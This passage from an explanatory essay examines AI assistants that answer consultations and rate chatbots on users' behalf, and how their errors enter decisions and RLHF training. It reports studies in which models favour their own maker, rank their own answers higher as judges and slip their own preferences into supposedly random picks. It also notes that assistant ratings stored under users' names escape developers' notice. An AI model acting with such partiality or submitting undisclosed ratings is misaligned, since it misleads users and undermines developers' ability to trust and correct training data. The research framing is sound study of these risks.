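This is encouraging, but the procedure made success fairly easy for the representatives. The mediator still had everyone's real opinions and tended to ignore unusual criticisms. In one example, a participant worried that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad, but the smaller trained model just agreed with the draft. This omits the person's objection but might hardly change the final statement. The test also doesn't show whether a model could have supplied the opinions, and no participant judged the new statements. Jarrett and colleagues present their representatives as a tool for simulating decisions and don't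 recommend using them in place of people.

### When delegating is worth it

A representative that slightly changes the outcome might still be worth using if it saves enough effort. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025) study this trade-off in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, using game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what other people choose. Two people each decide how much to tell an AI agent. On average, the agent reports

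$$\lambda\theta + (1-\lambda)\mu$$

where $\theta$ is the person's real preference, $\mu$ is the model's default and $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 as the person tells the agent more. The decision is the average of the two reports. Telling an agent everything would take unlimited effort, so neither person does.

Suppose the model's default is to close Mill Street for four hours a week, and each agent reports a figure halfway between that and what its user wants. If Ana wants two hours and Ben wants six, the agents report three and five. The average is four, which is what Ana and Ben would have reached themselves. If Ana wants six hours and Ben wants ten, the agents report five and seven, and the decision is six hours instead of eight. The pull towards the default cancels out only if people are on opposite sides of it.

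The six-hour decision gives Ana exactly the hours she wants but leaves Ben four hours short instead of two. So people whose views are close to the model's default can gain from delegation while the group as a whole gets a worse decision. This could make it hard to agree on whether to allow agents or which model to use.

Chen and colleagues count a person's loss as the squared distance between the decision and what they wanted, plus the effort they spent. Agents then reduce the pair's total loss if

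$$C > g^2 + \bar{c}$$

where $C$ is each person's effort in taking part directly, $g$ is the gap between the decisions with and without agents, and $\bar{c}$ is the average effort of briefing an agent. In the second Mill Street example $g$ is two, so taking part would have to cost each person at least four units more than briefing an agent. Agents never improve the pair's combined fit with the decision, so the whole benefit comes from saved effort.

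People on the same side of the default also have a reason to leave the briefing to each other. This could be worse in a large consultation. If the result is an average over 10,000 residents, one person's briefing will hardly affect it, so many people may not bother. The result could then be close to the AI model's default even if most residents want something else. Chen and colleagues' model may also overstate the benefit of briefing, because it assumes that more information always brings an agent closer to its user, which the results on digital twins call into doubt.

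People may also delegate too readily. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reviews research on *liquid democracy*, in which voters can hand their vote to someone they trust, who can pass it on again. In experiments by Campbell and colleagues, people delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted, and their groups did worse than if everyone had voted. Delegation can do harm even when the delegate is better informed. If three voters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right 78% of the time. If all three delegate to an expert who is right 75% of the time, the group will be right only 75% of the time. Millions of people could similarly delegate to one popular AI model.

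### Imperfect proxies or missing people

Without a proxy, people often don't answer at all, and those who do may be unrepresentative. In both examples below, 20% of residents answer for themselves and AI assistants answer for everyone else. In the first example, the assistants answer correctly for 68% of supporters and 68% of opponents. In the second, they answer correctly for 90% of supporters and 60% of opponents.

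| Support for the closure | Proxies help | Proxies hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who answer themselves | 40% | 47% |
| Everyone else, true figure | 65% | 44.5% |
| Everyone else, according to proxies | 55.4% | 62.3% |
| All residents, true figure | 60% | 45% |
| Result from direct answers only | 40% | 47% |
| Result with proxies added | 52.3% | 59.2% |

In the first example, counting only direct answers would defeat a proposal that most residents support, and adding proxies puts the majority ahead. In the second, the residents who answered were nearly representative, and adding proxies reverses the result. Adding proxies makes the total more accurate whenever their figure for the absent residents is closer to those residents' actual views than the figure for those who took part. Turnout affects the size of the error but not which method is more accurate.

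Majumdar and colleagues found that AI votes work better for likely abstainers than for random voters, which is some evidence for the favourable case. They removed the 126 Aarau voters with little interest in politics, then replaced 94 of them with AI. This recovered up to 50% more of the lost agreement with the original result than replacing random voters did. The counting rule may matter as much as the proxies. Under *equal shares*, which gives each voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they voted for, 84% of the winning projects still won with 80% of voters missing.

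Proxies are less useful to people who almost never take part. In *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025) simulated 20 voters over 50 decisions, mostly under rules designed to stop the same people from losing every time. Software learned from each absent voter's past votes and voted for them. This kept the results about as fair as they would be with full turnout until people missed more than half the votes. When people hardly ever voted, the software had too few past votes to learn from.

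The simulation also favored the software, because the voters chose by the same kind of formula the software used to predict them, and they were absent at random. Real absentees often have different views from regular voters, which is why their absence matters.

The city could also ask a few hundred of the absent residents directly. If it chose 400 at random and all of them answered, the margin of error for the absent residents would be about 4.9 points, smaller than with either set of proxies. The city could also combine the 400 answers with the proxies' answers by measuring how far the proxies were off for those 400 and correcting the rest. In the second example, subtracting the average error would reduce the margin only to 4.8 points, and choosing the best weight for the proxies' answers would reduce it to about 4.2, so most of the useful information would come from the 400 people. It would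 be difficult to persuade all of them to answer, since they didn't reply the first time.

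## Training and steering AI on preferences reported by another AI

A *delegated preference* is a preference that reaches a decision-maker or a training process through a proxy. If a proxy's answer is wrong and a city counts it, the damage is usually limited to one decision, but if an AI company trains a model on the same answer, the mistake can affect how the model responds to everyone, including what it reports when it later answers for someone else.

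### How a model learns from choices

Companies train chatbots partly on people's choices between two answers to the same question. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The company first trains a language model on good example answers. People then compare pairs of its answers, and the company uses their choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that gives each answer a score. Finally, the company adjusts the language model to produce answers that score higher, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

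The difference between two scores corresponds to a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of answers A and B. Training adjusts the scores to fit people's choices as closely as possible. If 80% of people choose A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If people are evenly split, the gap is zero.

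Developers already use AI to make some of these choices. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) describes Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a model compares two answers under a written list of principles. The developer knows that a machine made these comparisons. But if Ana's assistant filled in the rating that a chatbot requests after a conversation, the developer wouldn't know, because the rating would be submitted under her name.

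Paid raters who consult a chatbot create the same problem. ChatGPT use was rare on Prolific but concentrated among a few workers, so a dataset that relied on those workers could contain many answers written with ChatGPT. Agents can also influence the principles that a model follows when it labels data. If a company based those principles on a consultation like Google DeepMind's, the agents' errors could affect every label the model produced.

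### Random errors weaken a preference

Random errors make a preference between two answers look weaker, just as they narrowed the lead in the Mill Street vote. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives the same formula for a rater that sometimes reports comparisons the wrong way round. The table shows the effect on the fitted scores if proxies flip 32% of choices, which was the error rate of the relatives who predicted patients' treatment choices.

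| True share preferring A | Reported share | True score gap | Fitted score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 51.8% | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 80% | 60.8% | 1.39 | 0.44 |
| 99% | 67.6% | 4.60 | 0.74 |

Answer A still gets the higher score in every row, but the gap between the scores shrinks most where the preference is strongest. Even if everyone preferred A, only 68% of the reports would favor it, which limits the gap to 0.75. An almost unanimous objection to a chatbot giving out someone's home address would then look like a moderate preference. This could matter when the company weighs privacy against helpfulness.

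More data can make up for some of the noise. With 32% of choices flipped, a developer would need roughly 11 times as many comparisons to be equally sure that most people prefer A in the example where 80% do. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested reward learning with 300,000 labels, 33.6% of which had been changed by noise. The results still followed the predicted trend, though slightly less closely, and the researchers suspect that more comparisons are needed for the noise to average out.

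A developer might not notice the weaker signal. In Wu's experiments with reward models, the reward signal halved when between one-sixth and one-third of the labels were corrupted. For an 80% preference, the score gap halves when about 22% of labels are flipped, which is within that range. Yet the standard measure of accuracy hardly changed, probably because it checks only whether the preferred answer scores higher, not by how much.

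### Shared errors can reverse it

Now suppose that 70% of users prefer A, but the language model behind their assistants would choose A only 20% of the time if it knew nothing about them. If the assistants' reports give equal weight to the two, 45% of them favour A. The fitted gap changes from 0.85 in favour of A to 0.20 in favour of B, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to answer B, which most users like less. For A to stay ahead, the assistants would have to give more than 60% of the weight to their users' preferences.

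If preferences reported by another AI share an error, collecting more of them would only make the developer more confident in the wrong result, as in a larger consultation. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that human raters could also pass a shared error on to the reward model, for example if they all work under stressful conditions.

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as "low-noise, high-bias". This understates the bias in human ratings, but it identifies a real danger. AI labels can look more reliable than human labels because they agree with one another more, even when they are further from what people want.

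Adding a few human labels doesn't solve this by itself. If 10% of the labels in the example came directly from users and 90% from their assistants, 47.5% would favour A, and B would still win. The developer would do better to use the human labels to measure the bias. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the probability that the AI prefers A and the probability that people do. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, mentions methods that combine many biased AI labels with a limited number of good human ones. But the developer has to know which labels came from people and which from AI, and it won't if an assistant's rating is stored under its user's name.

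### What happens when companies train on AI feedback

AI feedback has worked well on some tasks. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision* describes research by Lee and colleagues in which an ordinary language model supplied the preferences used to train a reward model. The results were about as good as with human feedback on summarising texts and on helpful and harmless conversation. The GRAPE paper also reports that human evaluators had no significant preference between models trained on AI feedback and those trained on human feedback for summaries and helpful dialogue. It cites later work suggesting that many of the gains came from using a much stronger model to give the feedback.

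These results concern what people like on average, which a language model may predict quite well. One person's feedback is harder to predict. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) compared a model's predictions with individual users' feedback and found 61.6% accuracy, which it describes as too low for the model to replace people. If the errors were random, an 80% preference would appear as 57%, and the score gap would shrink from 1.39 to 0.28. That may be tolerable for a company that wants a generally pleasant chatbot, but probably not for one that wants to learn how its users differ.

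### The feedback loop

Training on delegated preferences could also make a model's mistakes last longer. The assistant's reports of users' preferences partly reflect its own defaults, the company trains the next model on those reports, and that model becomes the new assistant.

**Illustration with invented numbers.** Suppose users prefer A 70% of the time and the first model's default is 20%. In each round, the new model's view is a mix of what users want, with weight $w$, and the previous model's view, with weight $1-w$. After $t$ rounds, the remaining share of the original 50-point gap is

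$$(1-w)^t$$

| Weight on fresh user preferences | Gap left after five rounds | Model's view after five rounds | Rounds until the model favours A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 68% | 2 |
| 0.2 | 33% | 54% | 5 |
| 0.05 | 77% | 31% | 18 |

The model gets closer to its users in every row, but with a weight of 0.05 it takes 18 rounds to get the order right. That would be nine years if the company trained two new models a year. With no fresh signal, the model would never change.

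The illustration assumes that users' views stay the same. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), people answered moral questions in several sessions. For some participants, models trained on earlier answers got worse at predicting later ones in three of four settings. A slow loop would struggle to keep up with such changes.

Users might also move towards the model. If the model and its users each closed 5% of the gap between them in every round, they would eventually meet at 45%. A developer who then compared the assistants' reports with users' own answers would find that they matched, and would need a record of users' original views to see that the model had changed the majority's view.

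Researchers have observed separate steps of such a loop. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that a model trained to judge answers on another model's feedback ranked that model's answers too highly. Both the labels and the written explanations in the feedback contributed to this bias.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much AI judges favour models trained on answers from the judge or a related model. The average favouritism score was 23.6% when the judge itself had supplied the training answers, 8.9% when the judge and the supplier came from the same series, and 2.8% when they came from different series. When the researchers used a trained model's answers to train another model, the original judge still favoured the newest model, with a score of 19.3%.

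### When an assistant rates its maker

An assistant that fills in a feedback form may be reporting on the company that built it. Economists call this kind of conflict a *principal–agent problem*, in which someone delegates a decision to an agent with different information or aims. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) applies the idea to AI systems that shop for people. The user expects the system to act in their interest, but its developer shaped its behaviour, and it can only infer what the user wants from indirect evidence such as prompts and past behaviour.

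*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 news stories, each bad for one of the companies. AI judges rated how favourable the answers were. Models from four companies gave more favourable answers about their own maker than about the others. The difference was equivalent to about 0.6 points on a five-point scale for xAI, 0.3 for DeepSeek, 0.2 for Anthropic and 0.1 for OpenAI. The study found no such evidence for Google, Meta or Alibaba. In the four companies with an effect, the newest models were the least partial, perhaps because they were better at recognising a test.

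The favouritism can be hard to see in any one answer. In one experiment in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user with an interesting job had been offered a better-paid but duller one and asked for research on how much interesting work matters. One relevant paper argues that people can reshape a job to make it more meaningful, which makes a dull offer sound better. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, cited it in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic and in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. It often mentioned a possible conflict of interest in the first situation, but other models hardly ever did.

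Betley and colleagues found no such bias in OpenAI's models on this task, and found that Google's models were slightly biased against Google. They developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the results aren't a fair ranking of companies.

The researchers also had AI agents choose the best of four answers that all came from the same model but carried different labels. On everyday questions, Anthropic's agent favoured answers labelled as Claude's, and OpenAI's agent favoured answers labelled as GPT's. The bias disappeared when they told the agents to load only the questions and answers, without the labels.

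Which model an assistant favours may depend on which model it has been told it is. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave GPT-4o word-association tests through a programming interface that didn't tell it which model it was, and it showed no preference for its own name. It linked the name ChatGPT with positive words after they told it that it was ChatGPT, and favoured a rival model after they told it that it was that rival.

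But hiding the names doesn't remove a model's preference for its own writing. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, gave eight models 620 questions that US doctors had asked about patient care. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the models' names hidden. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias. It usually ranked its own answers first or second, while the others ranked them between fourth and fifth on average. Showing the names reduced the average bias by 0.09 places.

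Earlier research gives reasons for caution about such findings. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better. Models were most likely to favour their own wrong answers on tasks they were bad at, and reasoning at length before judging made this less likely. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies and attributed 89.6% of the measured self-preference to judges choosing partly at random when unsure.

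Neither objection fully explains the medical results. Ansari and colleagues compared different models' rankings of the same answer, so a model isn't counted as biased for writing good answers. Random choices would pull every answer towards the middle of the list. That could account for the small bias of Qwen 3.8 27B, whose answers ranked near the bottom. But Claude Opus 5's answers ranked near the top, so random choices would have made it rank them lower than the other models did, and it ranked them higher. Still, doctors hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so a model that disagreed with the other seven could sometimes have been right.

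None of these experiments asked an assistant to rate a product for a particular user, but they suggest two precautions. A company seeking feedback on its own service should ask the user directly. A company comparing chatbot answers should avoid having an assistant choose between an answer from the assistant's own model and one from a competitor's, even with the names removed.

### Answering, asking or leaving it blank

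An assistant that isn't sure what its user thinks can ask. If $p$ is the chance that its guess is wrong, $L$ the cost of a wrong answer and $c$ the cost of asking, it should answer on its own only if

$$pL < c$$

Suppose a question takes Ana one minute to answer, and a mistake would take her five minutes to fix. The assistant should answer for her if it has less than a 20% chance of being wrong, and ask her otherwise. If it can also leave the question blank, it should choose whichever of the three options it expects to be least bad for her.

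Leaving a chatbot rating blank will often be best. The company loses one label out of thousands, and Ana loses nothing. But a wrong rating does Ana almost no harm either, so an assistant that considers only her interests has little reason not to guess. If 100,000 assistants make the same wrong guess, the resulting model gets worse for everyone who uses it. Assistants therefore have to consider how a mistake would affect other people, and companies could help by not penalising blank ratings.

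Researchers have developed the same idea in *assistance games*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In these games, a person and a machine both do well if the outcome suits the person, but only the person knows which outcomes do. The machine has a reason to watch the person, ask questions and accept corrections only because it is uncertain of the person's preferences.

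Delegated preferences can make the machine certain too soon. Suppose a city's planning system starts with even odds on whether Ana supports closing Mill Street, then receives a yes in her name. If it assumes that she answered herself and that people report their own views correctly 90% of the time, it will calculate a 10% chance that she doesn't support the closure. Given the costs above, it will go ahead without asking.

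But suppose the yes came from an assistant like those in the earlier example, which report a yes for 90% of supporters and 40% of opponents. The probability that Ana supports the closure is then 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or 69%. The system has a 31% chance of being wrong, so it should ask. Two more yeses based on the same guess would add no information, but if the system treated all three as independent, it would raise the probability to 92%.

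### Preferences that don't settle the question

The ask-or-answer rule works only if an assistant recognises when it lacks an answer. In August 2026, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang tested this in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, using questions that a person's stated preferences didn't settle.

Suppose Ana ranks four goals for Mill Street from most to least important: keeping the bus stop, reducing traffic, bringing trade to the cafés and adding benches. The city offers her either the bus stop and the benches, or less traffic and more trade. Her ranking isn't enough to predict which pair she would choose, because the first pair contains both her favourite and her least favourite, and a ranking doesn't measure how much more she cares about one goal than another.

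Four models were tested on comparisons of this kind with much longer lists. When the ranking did not settle the question, they recognised this in 0% to 20% of cases, depending on the model and the type of ranking. When it did, they answered correctly 85% to 100% of the time. On unsettled questions, they nearly always chose the option with the highest-ranked item, even when that option contained only one item and the alternative contained 20. They seldom said that this was an assumption.

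Hosseini and colleagues then gave the models the option to say that there wasn't enough information. This helped on some tasks but caused new errors on others. In a test where the models had to work out a preference from a long chain of comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right every time without the option but only 33% of the time with it. Adding a "not sure" option could therefore make an assistant ask about things its user had already told it.

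These models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, and the questions were formal puzzles. But the pattern would be harmful in training data, because if assistants applied the same unstated rule for thousands of users, a reward model would learn the rule as if it were something people wanted.

If Ana has no opinion and her assistant tries to pick an answer at random, the answer may still reflect the assistant's own preferences. When Betley and colleagues asked models to pick one of two weekend activities completely at random for a group of friends, most models more often picked the activities they had rated highly elsewhere. Many did so even when they had access to a clock they could have used to make a random choice.

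### What people want to delegate

People differ widely in how much they want AI to do for them. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, November 2026) reported a survey of 289 US adults who had used AI. Each participant considered nine tasks from different areas of life, such as travel, money and mental health. They wanted AI to do none of the task in 16% of answers, all of it in 15%, and part of it in the rest.

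People wanted AI to do everything in 25% of the answers about communication but only 10% of those about mental health. They wanted it to do more if they trusted it more or had used AI for the task before, and less if they worried that life would become less fulfilling. People with that worry may not mind being asked, so an assistant that counted only the minutes it saved would ask them too rarely.

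Wheeler and colleagues emphasise that many participants wanted AI to do the work while they kept the final say. One wanted it to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. However, only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly asked for review or approval. The share who wanted this may be higher, since participants were asked only how they wanted the AI to perform the task.

The nine areas did not include voting, surveys or product feedback, and 62% of the participants had a positive attitude to AI. Someone happy to have an assistant book a flight might still object to it giving their opinions to a company or a council. Researchers could test this by adding those tasks to the same questionnaire, with separate questions about drafting, approving and sending an answer.

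### A hurried click or a well-informed guess

The case for delegated preferences is that people's direct feedback is often poor. Someone who clicks on one of two answers while making dinner may not have read either to the end. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reviews research showing that people's ratings are influenced by things they weren't asked to judge. They prefer answers that agree with them, and they rate confident answers as more factual than they are. An assistant that knows its user checks sources and dislikes flattery might choose whichever of two answers the user would prefer after reading both carefully.

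This is plausible, especially if Ana has told the assistant what she cares about. But AI judges can be superficial too. In Ansari and colleagues' study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a ranking 1.31 places higher. An assistant could also depart from Ana's click because of its own default, and the developer couldn't easily tell this from better judgment.

An experiment could test whether people's quick choices or their assistants' predictions are closer to the choices people make after careful thought. Researchers would ask people to choose quickly between pairs of answers and have each person's assistant predict their considered choice. The same people would later get time, sources and opposing arguments, and choose again without seeing their first choice or the assistant's prediction.

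The informative pairs are those where the click and the assistant disagree. Suppose the quick click matches the considered choice on 70 of 100 pairs, and the assistant disagrees with the click on 25. If the considered choice matches the assistant on 15 of those and the click on 10, the assistant is right on 75 of the 100 pairs, five more than the click. The same model should also make predictions without Ana's records. If it is still right on 75, the gain comes from knowing what people in general prefer after some thought, and a company could get the same gain without claiming to speak for Ana.

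The test should include questions on which the model's default differs from what many people conclude after reflection, because an assistant that just repeats its default would do well on questions where the two match. Finally, researchers could train one model on the clicks and another on the assistants' reports, then ask people to compare the two models' answers carefully without knowing which model wrote each answer. If people preferred the second model, including people whose views are far from the default, that would be good evidence for training on delegated preferences.
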